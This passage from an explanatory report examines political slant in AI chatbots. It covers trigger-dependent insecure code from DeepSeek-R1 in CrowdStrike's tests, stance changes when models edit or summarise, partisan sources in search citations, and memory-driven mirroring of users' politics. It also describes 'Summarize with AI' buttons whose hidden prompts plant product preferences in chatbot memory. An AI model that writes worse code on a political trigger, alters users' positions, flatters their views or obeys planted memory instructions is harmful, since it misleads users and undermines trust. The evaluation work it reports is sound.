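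The closest research to homework help is a study of chatbot answers about historical events by the Yale sociologist Daniel Karell and colleagues. They chose history because people's understanding of it shapes their identities and worldviews. According to PsyPost, they found that a slant in routine factual answers could influence political beliefs. A student who asks what ended the Great Depression may not think of the question as political, but the answer can credit government spending or play it down.

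History is a small part of what students ask chatbots about. Much of the tutoring is presumably in mathematics, science and languages, where political slant is less likely to appear. Results for cars and recipes are a poor guide to advice about health, money or children. Of these, parenting seems the most likely to have a hidden political side, since conservative and progressive parents often disagree about discipline, religion and gender. Researchers could test this by adapting Stray and colleagues' method to have parents from both parties rate the same answers.

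### A political word in a coding task

Programming has no obvious politics, so it is a useful test of whether a political word can affect unrelated work. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the full model directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results.

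The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks, such as handling payments or connecting to a database. A system prompt told it who the code was for, for example "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Each task ran five times with each of 121 versions of this prompt, giving 30,250 answers. A model judge then rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. Compared with a human's ratings of 85 answers, the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

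With no trigger words in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code, and CrowdStrike still calls it a very capable coding model. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. That is about one more vulnerable answer in every 12, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

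In a larger task, the testers asked for a website for a Uyghur community group. The model wrote a working site, but its administrator page didn't check who was logging in, so anyone could open it. The code had severe flaws every time the testers repeated the request. When they asked for a football fan club website instead, the flaws were much milder.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases the reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal.

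The headline comparison changes two things at once. The prompt that produced vulnerable answers 27.2% of the time mentioned both an industrial control system and Tibet, while the 19% baseline mentioned neither. CrowdStrike also tested the control system without Tibet, which would have been the better baseline, but did not publish that figure. Non-political features of a prompt can affect security too. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models introduced more vulnerabilities as prompts became less clear, complete and consistent, and *The Language of Security* (2026) cites evidence that small changes in wording can make code less correct.

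Chance may also explain part of the Tibet result. Each version of the system prompt produced only 250 answers, so the margin of error is about five points either way. A gap of 8.2 points between two such samples would be barely statistically significant on its own. But with 120 versions compared against the baseline, about six would reach significance at the usual 5% level by chance, and CrowdStrike reports no correction for this. Chance is a less convincing explanation for why the results CrowdStrike highlights involve subjects the Chinese government finds sensitive.

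The effect may not be specific to Chinese politics. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, an account of CrowdStrike's earlier results, reports nearly twice as many flaws in code for the militant group Islamic State, which few governments would want a model to help. Training may have led the model to associate a range of groups with wrongdoing and write worse code for all of them. CrowdStrike similarly thinks that DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code, and that training it to follow the Communist Party's values may have had this unintended effect.

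### Has anyone repeated the result?

A researcher who posts on LessWrong as gersonkroiz tried with colleagues to reproduce the CrowdStrike result and could not. They point out that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design, and that their own lack of a security background may have affected how they instructed their judge. The failure is weak evidence against the effect, but it shows that outsiders can't easily check the result.

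The consulting firm Booz Allen ran a similar test in May 2026 with four Chinese models and one American one. It compared ordinary coding requests with the same requests made on behalf of a US government agency (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026).

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government agency |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
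| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

Only Qwen shows a large effect. Booz Allen's summary that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code is accurate, but it treats DeepSeek's 5% increase the same as Qwen's 130%. According to the technical appendix, the firm did 3,389 runs but could score only 1,016 of them because of refusals. That leaves about 200 scored runs per model, spread over eight tasks and 27 triggers. The firm published no margins of error, and the smaller changes could easily be chance.

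The design improved on CrowdStrike's in one respect, by adding neutral controls such as a restaurant and a photographer's portfolio. It also paired some requests about China with matching ones about Russia, such as a program to detect each country's state hackers. The Chinese models tended to refuse the requests about China and accept the ones about Russia. This is good evidence of political censorship, but asking for software to detect Chinese state hackers is not an everyday task.

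Both testers have a commercial interest in the subject. CrowdStrike sells security products, including protection for AI systems. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that recommends banning Chinese models from government work and advertises its expertise in testing them. The firm concedes that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and it calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment.

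Outside experts interviewed by Fox News disagreed about the Booz Allen test. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said that the prompts were unnatural and that the firm had published too little evidence to support its causal claims. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible but thought the difference in security was probably small in practice. He also said that a trigger could reach a model without anyone typing it, because coding agents read a project's files, which often begin with a licence notice naming the company or agency that owns them.

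When the prompt contains no political trigger, the choice of model seems to make little political difference to coding advice. Amplifying asked Chinese models and Claude to choose tools for software projects in categories where Chinese and American products compete, such as Alipay and Stripe for payments. The prompts didn't name any supplier or mention China. In English, the Chinese models made nearly the same choices as Claude, although a commercial or patriotic bias should have shown up in this test if they had one.

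## Does a model change the position in a text that it edits or summarises?

A user can ask a chatbot to tidy a letter about a new bus lane or a school board without asking it a political question. About a quarter of ChatGPT messages involve writing, and in many of them the user supplies a text for the model to edit. If the model also changes what the text argues, the user may send out an opinion that isn't quite their own. Similarly, a summary of an article or a colleague's long email could misrepresent the original's position to the reader.

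### Writers who let the model draft

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. Of the 55, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with it, including 12 who refused to let it write any of the essay. The other 27 relied on it heavily. Another model, GPT-4o, then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral.

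The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. The paper's test statistic suggests that the shares were roughly seven in ten and four in ten, if the test compared them directly. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone were with theirs.

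Participants chose how much to use the model, so random assignment doesn't make the heavy users comparable to the control group. If people without a strong view relied on GPT-4o mini most, heavy users would look more neutral than the control group, and light users less neutral, even if the model changed nobody's position. A fair test would compare all 55 people who had the model with the 45 who did not, but the 68.9% figure leaves out half of the 55.

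The model probably had some effect. Essays by heavy users contained half as many pronouns as those by the control group and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. They also closely resembled one another, which is hard to explain by the writers' indifference alone. But the question isn't partisan, and "it depends" is a sensible answer to it. A person writing to a senator about abortion usually has a firm view and would probably notice if it disappeared from the letter. GPT-4o mini also dates from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

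### Edits to a finished essay

More careful users write the text themselves and ask a model only to revise it. Abdulhai and colleagues studied this with 86 student essays for or against self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

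The researchers measured the changes with embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. All three models moved the essays further and in much the same direction, to a region that contained no human essays. But embeddings reflect style and subject matter as well as opinion, so removing a personal anecdote can move an essay a long way without changing the opinion it expresses.

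According to the paper, large shifts appeared even when the models made minimal edits. But the prompt for those edits, given in the appendix, was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". A model that replaced most of the sentences was still following that prompt, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when people ask for light corrections.

The grammar prompt is closer to what typical users would type. When a model received only the essay and a request to revise its grammar, the average shift was between 0.010 and 0.013. When it also received the expert's comments, the shift was about three times as large (0.03 to 0.04), which isn't surprising, since the comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording. With a second type of embedding, which has a different scale, two of the models moved essays by 0.04 to 0.05 for grammar and by 0.24 to 0.35 for the rewrite.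 Asking for grammar alone seems fairly safe on average.

An edit with a small measured shift can still contain a serious error. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so perhaps America was not ready for them. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. This reversed the student's reasoning and left a sentence that no longer made sense. Swapping two words barely changes an embedding, so we can't tell from the averages how common such reversals are. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed a conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count.

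They also think the edits drifted towards support for self-driving cars. In one essay that already favoured the cars, GPT-5 mini cut the student's list of objections and kept the list of benefits. Enthusiasm for a technology is a position, but not clearly a left-wing or right-wing one.

### An opinion that passes through two models

Sometimes both the sender and the recipient of a message use a model. For example, an employee asks a chatbot to turn a one-line opinion into a memo, and a manager asks another chatbot to summarise it. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested whether the opinion changes in this process.

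The researchers used 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree and disagree strongly. A model received a proposition and a stance and wrote an argument of up to 100 words. In a separate session with no memory of the first, the same model then read the argument and picked the stance it expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each stance on each proposition, with nine models.

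The stance preservation rate is the average share of cases in which the second session recovers the original stance. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time, "agree" 14.7%, "neutral" 70.3%, "disagree" 13.6% and "disagree strongly" 98.2%, so its rate is:

(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) ÷ 5 = 0.593

Guessing at random would give 0.2. None of the nine models exceeded 0.7 with the standard prompts, and GPT-4.1 came closest with 0.686.

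Most of the losses took one of three forms. In *polarisation*, a moderate stance becomes a strong stance on the same side. In *deviation from neutrality*, a neutral text becomes one that takes a side. In *flipping*, support becomes opposition, or the reverse. The table shows how often each happened with GPT-5.4, using the standard prompts and using the best configuration the researchers tried.

| Outcome for GPT-5.4 | Standard prompts | With self-checking and more reasoning |
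|---|---|---|
| Stance preserved | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| Polarisation | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Deviation from neutrality | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| Flipping | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Other changes | 0.2% | 2.0% |

In the best configuration, the prompts told the model to check its work as an impartial reviewer would, and a setting made it reason for longer before answering. The self-checking prompt alone raised the rate only to 63.7%, and "agree" came out as opposition a quarter of the time, up from 7.6%. Adding the longer reasoning cut that to 1% and raised recovery of "agree" to 72.2%. But recovery of "neutral" fell to 60.7%, below the 70.3% that GPT-5.4 reached with the standard prompts.

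The 59% preservation rate overstates the problem for most users because it counts a shift between "agree" and "agree strongly" as a change of position. If both count as support, and both kinds of disagreement count as opposition, GPT-5.4 preserved the position 92% of the time. When the original stance took a side, the second session recovered the same side in about 98% of cases. Weaker models did much worse, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Gemma model each flipping the stance in about 18% of all cases.

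Agreement and strong agreement are also hard to tell apart in a 100-word argument. Nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on whether to abandon AI, and a typical person matched the group's majority label only 74% of the time. When GPT-5.4 labelled the arguments itself, it matched the majority label 47% of the time.

The human labels also show whether errors arose in writing the arguments or in reading them. When GPT-5.4 had to agree mildly that the world should abandon AI, people read all 20 of its arguments as opposing the idea, so the mistake was in the writing. One argument began by stating that AI should *not* be abandoned. When GPT-5.4 had to disagree mildly, people recognised the mild disagreement, but the model read all 20 arguments as strong disagreement. This was a single proposition about AI itself, so it may be an unusually bad case.

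### Neutral essays and exaggerated arguments

The two studies seem to disagree. Heavy users of GPT-4o mini produced more neutral essays, but GPT-5.4 never made a stance neutral with the standard prompts and often exaggerated it.

The instructions probably explain most of the difference. Liu and colleagues asked the model to argue for a given stance, and an argument is normally one-sided. In the happiness trial, a participant could paste in the question without giving an opinion, and a chatbot usually answers an open question by discussing both sides. Similarly, the Swedish writing study found many balanced texts when the request gave no opinion and very few when it did.

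GPT-4o sorted the happiness essays into only three groups, so an essay that went from mild to passionate support would have stayed in the same group. The trial therefore could not have detected the most common error in Liu and colleagues' study.

A model can also change a text's tone without changing its position. *CLEAR* (2025) had Llama 3.1 improve arguments written by people and found the new versions slightly closer to neutral in sentiment on average. A calmer text can still argue the same position, and can even be more persuasive if readers take its calm as a sign of expertise.

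For a typical user, the direction of the shift probably depends on how much of an opinion they give the model. A student who gives a chatbot only an essay title is likely to get a balanced essay, while one who types "I think fuel tax should go up a bit" may get a text that argues for the increase with more conviction than the student has. This is an inference from two different experiments, and nobody has compared the two requests directly with ordinary users. Whether such texts then change the writer's own opinion is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes from experiments with writing suggestions.

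Neither study sorts its results by party. Strengthening a moderate stance has no political direction if it happens equally to supporters and opponents of a fuel tax, but the changes would favour progressives if conservative arguments were flipped or softened more often than progressive ones. Liu and colleagues have published their data, so another researcher could label the propositions by party and check whether this happens. For now, the best evidence on direction comes from news summaries.

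### Summaries of the news

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested the features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser, Comet, that summarise the page a reader has open. The study used 13,777 political articles from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning American outlets. In February and March 2026, the researchers had each browser summarise every article on default settings, as an ordinary reader would. GPT-5.2 then rated the articles and summaries for ideology and for their stance towards each party.

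On average, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, while 94.7% of neutral articles got neutral summaries. The browsers neutralised 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of articles critical of them. For Democrats, the figures were nearly equal, at 34.9% of favourable articles and 33.3% of critical ones.

This looks like a bias against Republicans, but the starting material complicates the picture. The sample contained 4,203 articles critical of Republicans and only 835 favourable ones. The browsers therefore neutralised about 950 of the critical articles, and about 340 of the favourable ones. The paper's counts of each rating make it possible to calculate averages for the whole sample, in which negative numbers mean left-leaning or critical:

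| | Ideology (−2 to +2) | Stance towards Democrats (−1 to +1) | Stance towards Republicans (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Edge summaries | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| Chrome summaries | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Comet summaries | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.21 |

All three browsers made the coverage of both parties slightly less hostile. Edge moved the average a little to the left, and the other two moved it to the right by even less. Someone who read summaries of the whole sample would hardly notice a political shift.

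Individual users don't read the whole sample, though, so the effect on them depends on which articles they summarise. Edge produced neutral summaries of 53% of articles that praise Republicans but only 24% of articles that attack them, so a conservative who summarises the first kind will see this change more often than a liberal who summarises the second. Edge also toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, a gap that did not appear in Chrome or Comet.

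Part of the difference may come from how journalists write. Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and found that support for a party often came through flattering framing or one-sided quotation, which is easily lost in a summary. Criticism tended to be an article's main content, which a faithful summary has to keep. Attacks on Democrats were often a side theme in articles that praised Republicans, so they were easier to drop than attacks on Republicans.

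That doesn't fully explain Edge's behaviour. Edge usually introduced its summaries as clear and concise, but sometimes as clear and *neutral*. It used the second wording in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of its summaries of pro-Democratic ones. Edge therefore seems to respond to something about pro-Republican articles in particular, although most of its summaries of them don't contain the word "neutral".

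The direction also varied by topic. Among neutral articles on gender and diversity programmes, 14% got a left-leaning summary and 3% a right-leaning one. For immigration, the figures were 10% and 2%. On Israel and the Middle East, the browsers toned down 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. A reader who follows one issue closely could see a steady slant that an overall average would not show.

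These results depend on GPT-5.2's ratings, which matched a person's on ideology 80% of the time in a check of 25 articles and their summaries. That is accurate enough to detect the general softening but leaves some doubt about shifts as small as Edge's 0.04 points. A short text also has less room for loaded language, so length could explain some of the softening. The study had to leave out two outlets, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. Whatever the reason for the refusals, readers of Breitbart, a conservative site, may get no summary at all.

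### Several articles at once

Results are less reassuring for summaries that combine several sources. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models summarise groups of articles about the same event. Each group included at least one article each from the left, the centre and the right. The models gave too little space to centrist content and too much to partisan content. Larger models were not consistently fairer than mid-sized ones, and asking models to be fair helped only some of them.

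This doesn't necessarily conflict with the browser study. A model that summarises one partisan article can make it milder by dropping the adjectives. A model that combines several articles also has to choose whose claims to include, and partisan claims may stand out more than plain reporting. The measurement may exaggerate the problem, because a small classifier labelled each sentence of a summary as left, right or centre. A summary that fairly reported what each party said could therefore score as highly partisan. The models tested were also open ones from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, not the commercial products in the browsers.

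### Translation

A translation should leave the speaker's position unchanged, so any consistent difference between parties is easier to call a fault. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, had five open models translate speeches from the European Parliament between 21 languages and scored the results against the official translations. For each of the 420 language pairs, they ranked eight political groups by how well a model had translated their speeches, from 0 points for the worst to 7 for the best. With a fair model, every group would average 3.5 points.

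The centre-right, centre-left and liberal groups scored highest with every model. With Llama 3.1 70B, they averaged 5.8, 5.5 and 5.2 points on one of the two quality measures, while the far-left group averaged 0.3 and members without a group 2.4. The Greens scored 1.1 on this measure but slightly above average on the other. The large established groups did better than most of the smaller ones, and quality didn't rise or fall steadily from left to right.

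Rankings exaggerate small gaps, because a group that is always slightly worse gets no points. For Llama's translations into English, the score for overlap with the official version ranged only from about 39.8 out of 100 for the far left to 41.6 for the centre-left. Lerner and Yvon found that the topics of the speeches also affected quality, though party had a separate effect. A clumsier translation can make a speaker less persuasive even if it isn't slanted.

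Some smaller studies have looked at slant itself. *We're Cooked!* (2026) reviews research from 2025 that found a left-leaning bias in translations from Hebrew into English and a right-leaning one from English into Hebrew, though not with every model. It also describes a 2026 study by Smirnov in which a model's translation of a controversial document from a civil-society group made the document sound legitimate or illegitimate depending on whether the source text was in Russian or Ukrainian. Readers who know only the target language can't spot this slant, because they can't compare the translation with the original as they could compare an edited letter with their own draft.

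## What do web search and memory add to a chatbot's slant?

Most tests of political slant send a question to a model through the API and score the reply. In a consumer chatbot, the same model also receives standing instructions, notes about the user and web pages. Any of these can make its answer more or less slanted.

### What happens between the question and the answer

Suppose a nurse in Ohio asks ChatGPT where the state's Senate candidates stand on corruption. The product first decides which model should answer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI has a router that moves particularly sensitive conversations to a model that reasons before it replies. The product then combines the system prompt, any instructions the nurse has saved about how ChatGPT should treat her, what its memory holds from past chats, and her question into one text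 for the model to read. The system prompt may ask for balance on political subjects, as Anthropic's does for Claude. Because the memory is part of that text, a complaint about hospital managers that she typed in March can influence an answer in October.

If the model searches the web, it writes a query, which may differ from what the user typed. A search system returns a ranked list of pages, and the model receives extracts from some of them before writing an answer with links. Slant can come from the wording of the query, the ranking, or which claims from those pages end up in the answer.

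ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 users and found that the system had created 96% of them on its own. About half contained psychological insights about the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar 95% for 7,051 memory updates. The nurse's account may therefore contain plenty of clues to her politics even if she never asked ChatGPT to remember anything about them.

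The Algorithms+Elections Project notes that even with memory switched off, models can often see a user's full name, approximate location and data about how that person uses the product.

### Do products and the API give different answers?

Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the API versions of the same models, which OpenAI provides for evaluation. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. For the ChatGPT half, research assistants pasted the messages into the website by hand. Two of the assistants graded every reply for behaviour such as flattery, escalation and pushback.

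GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website. GPT-5 showed more on the website, but the difference was smaller. An API test can therefore make a product look better or worse than it is. The assistants used temporary chats, so memory can't explain the differences.

The API's results also changed over time. In an August 2025 run of the same scenarios, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar factor, although the model's name hadn't changed. With only 14 conversations for each model and access route, the exact ratios are imprecise, but such a large reversal is hard to attribute to chance. Some differences between a product and the API may therefore come from slightly different versions of a model.

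A much larger comparison found a smaller gap. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the app within seconds of each other. They switched off memory, and they disabled web search or, for Gemini, told the model not to use it. Average accuracy across nine benchmarks was still 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The largest gap was on a sycophancy test, which describes a personal dispute from each side in turn and checks whether the model agrees with whoever is writing. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better on this test through the API than in the app.

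Hidden system prompts seem to explain little of the gap. When the researchers added publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests, the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Those prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, but an auditor still can't count on reproducing a product by copying its instructions.

Answers also vary more between real accounts than between API requests. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, 93% of API replies named Tesla, compared with 35% of replies from users' accounts. The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old.

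A chatbot's API and app can also show different links. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice, found that Gemini's API displayed 661 different websites and its app displayed 376 in response to the same questions.

None of these four studies covered politics, so they can't show whether ChatGPT is further left or right than its API version. But they weaken any claim that an API score, such as Claude's 98.3% for even-handedness, describes what people read in the app. They also suggest that a single average could hide large differences between users. For political answers, whether it does depends mainly on memory.

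### ChatGPT with and without memory

The best evidence on memory and politics comes from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, which tested ChatGPT in people's own accounts just before the 2026 midterms. Between 31 October and 3 November, it recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The researchers asked participants for their party, ideology and voting intention but did not pass the answers on to ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent a set of political questions through their accounts and recorded the replies.

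The questions covered the candidates' positions on issues, the Trump administration (for example, how tariffs had affected the country), local election news and voting advice. In one, the user told ChatGPT that the cost of living mattered most to them and asked whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race. The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two model judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had drawn on memory.

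**Why ask four times?** ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, even when nothing about the user has changed. If the researchers had asked once with memory and once without, they would have mistaken this random variation for an effect of memory. The second answer without memory shows how much variation to expect anyway:

effect of memory = average difference (memory on vs off) − average difference (off vs off)

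Suppose two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points on average, while an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6. A single comparison would suggest that memory changes the slant by 0.6 points, but memory adds only 0.1 to the difference that exists without it.

The audit found that memory had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread around their average), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The project says this means personalised answers contain more partisan slant, but the figure only shows that memory changes the answers. The difference would grow in the same way if memory simply made ChatGPT more erratic.

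In the second result, answers with memory on moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own side. Democrats and Republicans each got answers slightly more favourable to their own party. Random errors by the judges are unlikely to explain this, because the errors would have to line up with the participant's politics.

If 0.12 standard deviations is about 0.1 points, 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points. The smallest change a judge can record on one answer is a full point, such as from neutral to slightly pro-Republican. An average shift of 0.08 points would result if one answer in twelve moved by one point and the rest didn't move. If both sides' answers moved equally, a Democrat and a Republican who asked the same question would get answers about a sixth of a point further apart than without memory, a difference neither would notice in a single answer.

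ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, even when people told it their priorities and asked directly. Memory also didn't substantially change the answers' tone or sources, so the partisan shift probably came from what the answers emphasized.

The project's researchers call these results preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. The shift towards the user's side is significant at the 5% level, but if it only just passes that threshold, the true shift could be between almost zero and about 0.2 standard deviations. People who agree to install a research extension may also use ChatGPT more than most, in which case its memory would hold more information about them. Researchers on a separate MIT team studying the same problem told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions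 about bias.

If the result holds, memory would add to a left lean for Democrats and cancel part of it for Republicans. An API test could then be roughly accurate for the average user but slightly off for nearly everyone who identifies with a party.

### When the model can guess the user's politics

A model can only adapt to political views it knows or can infer. When users state their views outright, the effect can be large, as when researchers opened a questionnaire with a statement of party affiliation. Lazovich found the same tendency in ChatGPT-3.5, which gave more positive statements about left-leaning figures to users who had said they were on the left. Memory usually contains weaker clues, such as a user's job, church or question about guns.

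For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking whatever they would normally ask one. The students sent 90 messages each on average. The researchers then had two models explain political topics with and without a student's chat history, and the students rated how well each explanation reflected their own views.

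GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately from the histories, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. Explanations mirrored the students' views more closely only when the model had inferred those views correctly. In those cases, mirroring was 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale than when the inference was wrong.

This is several times the shift in the Princeton audit, even allowing for the different scales, but the two figures measure different things. The students judged how far an explanation reflected their views, which is easier to detect than a tilt towards a party. The models also received the entire chat history, whereas ChatGPT's memory is a summary. Students whose politics a model can guess may also talk about politics more, or hold views closer to what the model would have written anyway.

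Newer models may also adapt less to the user. In the same study, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory profile of the user made its personal advice 45% more likely to be overly agreeable, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

Memory probably has almost no effect on the slant seen by someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets, because it contains little about their political views. People who often discuss politics with a chatbot are the most exposed, and they mostly get more of what they already think.

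OpenAI may want memory to shape answers more in future. According to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT should be fairly centrist by default but that users should be able to push it a long way towards "super woke" or conservative answers. Few people would call it hidden bias when a user asks for such answers, but it is harder to justify a chatbot that makes the same adjustment by guessing what the user wants.

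Outsiders can also tamper with memory. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies embedded in "Summarize with AI" buttons, according to CJR. When someone clicked a button, the prompt asked the chatbot for a summary and also told it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. A partisan website could use the same trick, although the cases Microsoft found came from companies.

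### Partisan sites that look like local news

Web search adds another source of slant, which depends on what different publishers put online. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 websites, six on the left and six on the right, that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. The sites include The Alaska Independent, run by American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator, owned by One Nation, a Republican-aligned group.

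Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site of this kind. The percentages for individual chatbots all fit 24 answers each:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 17 |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 13 |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 13 |
| Claude | 50.0% | 12 |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 10 |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | 9 |
| Grok | 29.2% | 7 |

With so few answers, each percentage has a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way. ChatGPT probably cites such sites more often than Grok, but the order of the chatbots between them could be due to chance.

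Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period, so the imbalance may reflect the supply of articles more than any preference in the models. The two figures add up to 48.2%, the share of answers that cited either kind of site, so no answer cited both.

Only one of the 168 answers disclosed that a site it cited was partisan. This is the audit's most useful finding because it doesn't depend on how common the sites are. A reader who sees "according to The Alaska Independent" has no reason to suspect a political network, and the chatbot's summary leaves out clues the site might have given, such as a page full of stories about one candidate.

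The 48.2% is a poor estimate of how often this happens to ordinary voters. If NewsGuard built its prompts around stories that these sites had covered, the sites would turn up more often than in a random sample of election questions. NewsGuard also benefits if people worry about the sources that chatbots use, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. That is no reason to dismiss the count, which anyone could check against the links, but NewsGuard also chose the sites and the prompts.

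### Citing a source and repeating its slant

NewsGuard counted citations but didn't measure whether the answers favoured anyone. A chatbot can cite a partisan site for something harmless, such as the date of a debate, and still write a balanced answer. In 13 of the answers (7.7%), a partisan site was the only source named in the text itself. The site probably had more influence on those answers, but they still might not have repeated its slant.

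An example from October 2026 shows how a citation can affect a chatbot's answer. Huo (2026) investigated sites of unknown origin for NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat, Sean McCann, first and said he had the most detailed published plan. Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann.

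The claim about the plan may well be true. But somebody set up a site that answered the kind of question a voter might ask, and ChatGPT treated the amount of published detail as a reason to put McCann first. His opponent could care just as much about prices and have no such site. Even a model with no political lean could produce this slant, because it comes from the choice of evidence.

In NPR's test, 19 ChatGPT responses, about half the total, cited a network of 37 sites that mostly back Democrats. Ten of the sites each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. NPR couldn't establish who runs the network. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a search system can evidently keep them out. The questions concerned races where such sites existed, but most House races aren't competitive.

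Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a broader study, in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time. Because an answer could fail on any of the three, it is unclear how many were slanted. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, which for many voters may be a bigger problem than slant.

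### Do conservative questions find conservative articles?

A question's wording can also affect which articles the search returns. Many search systems use a dense retriever, a program that turns the question and every document into embeddings and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested whether political wording changes the results.

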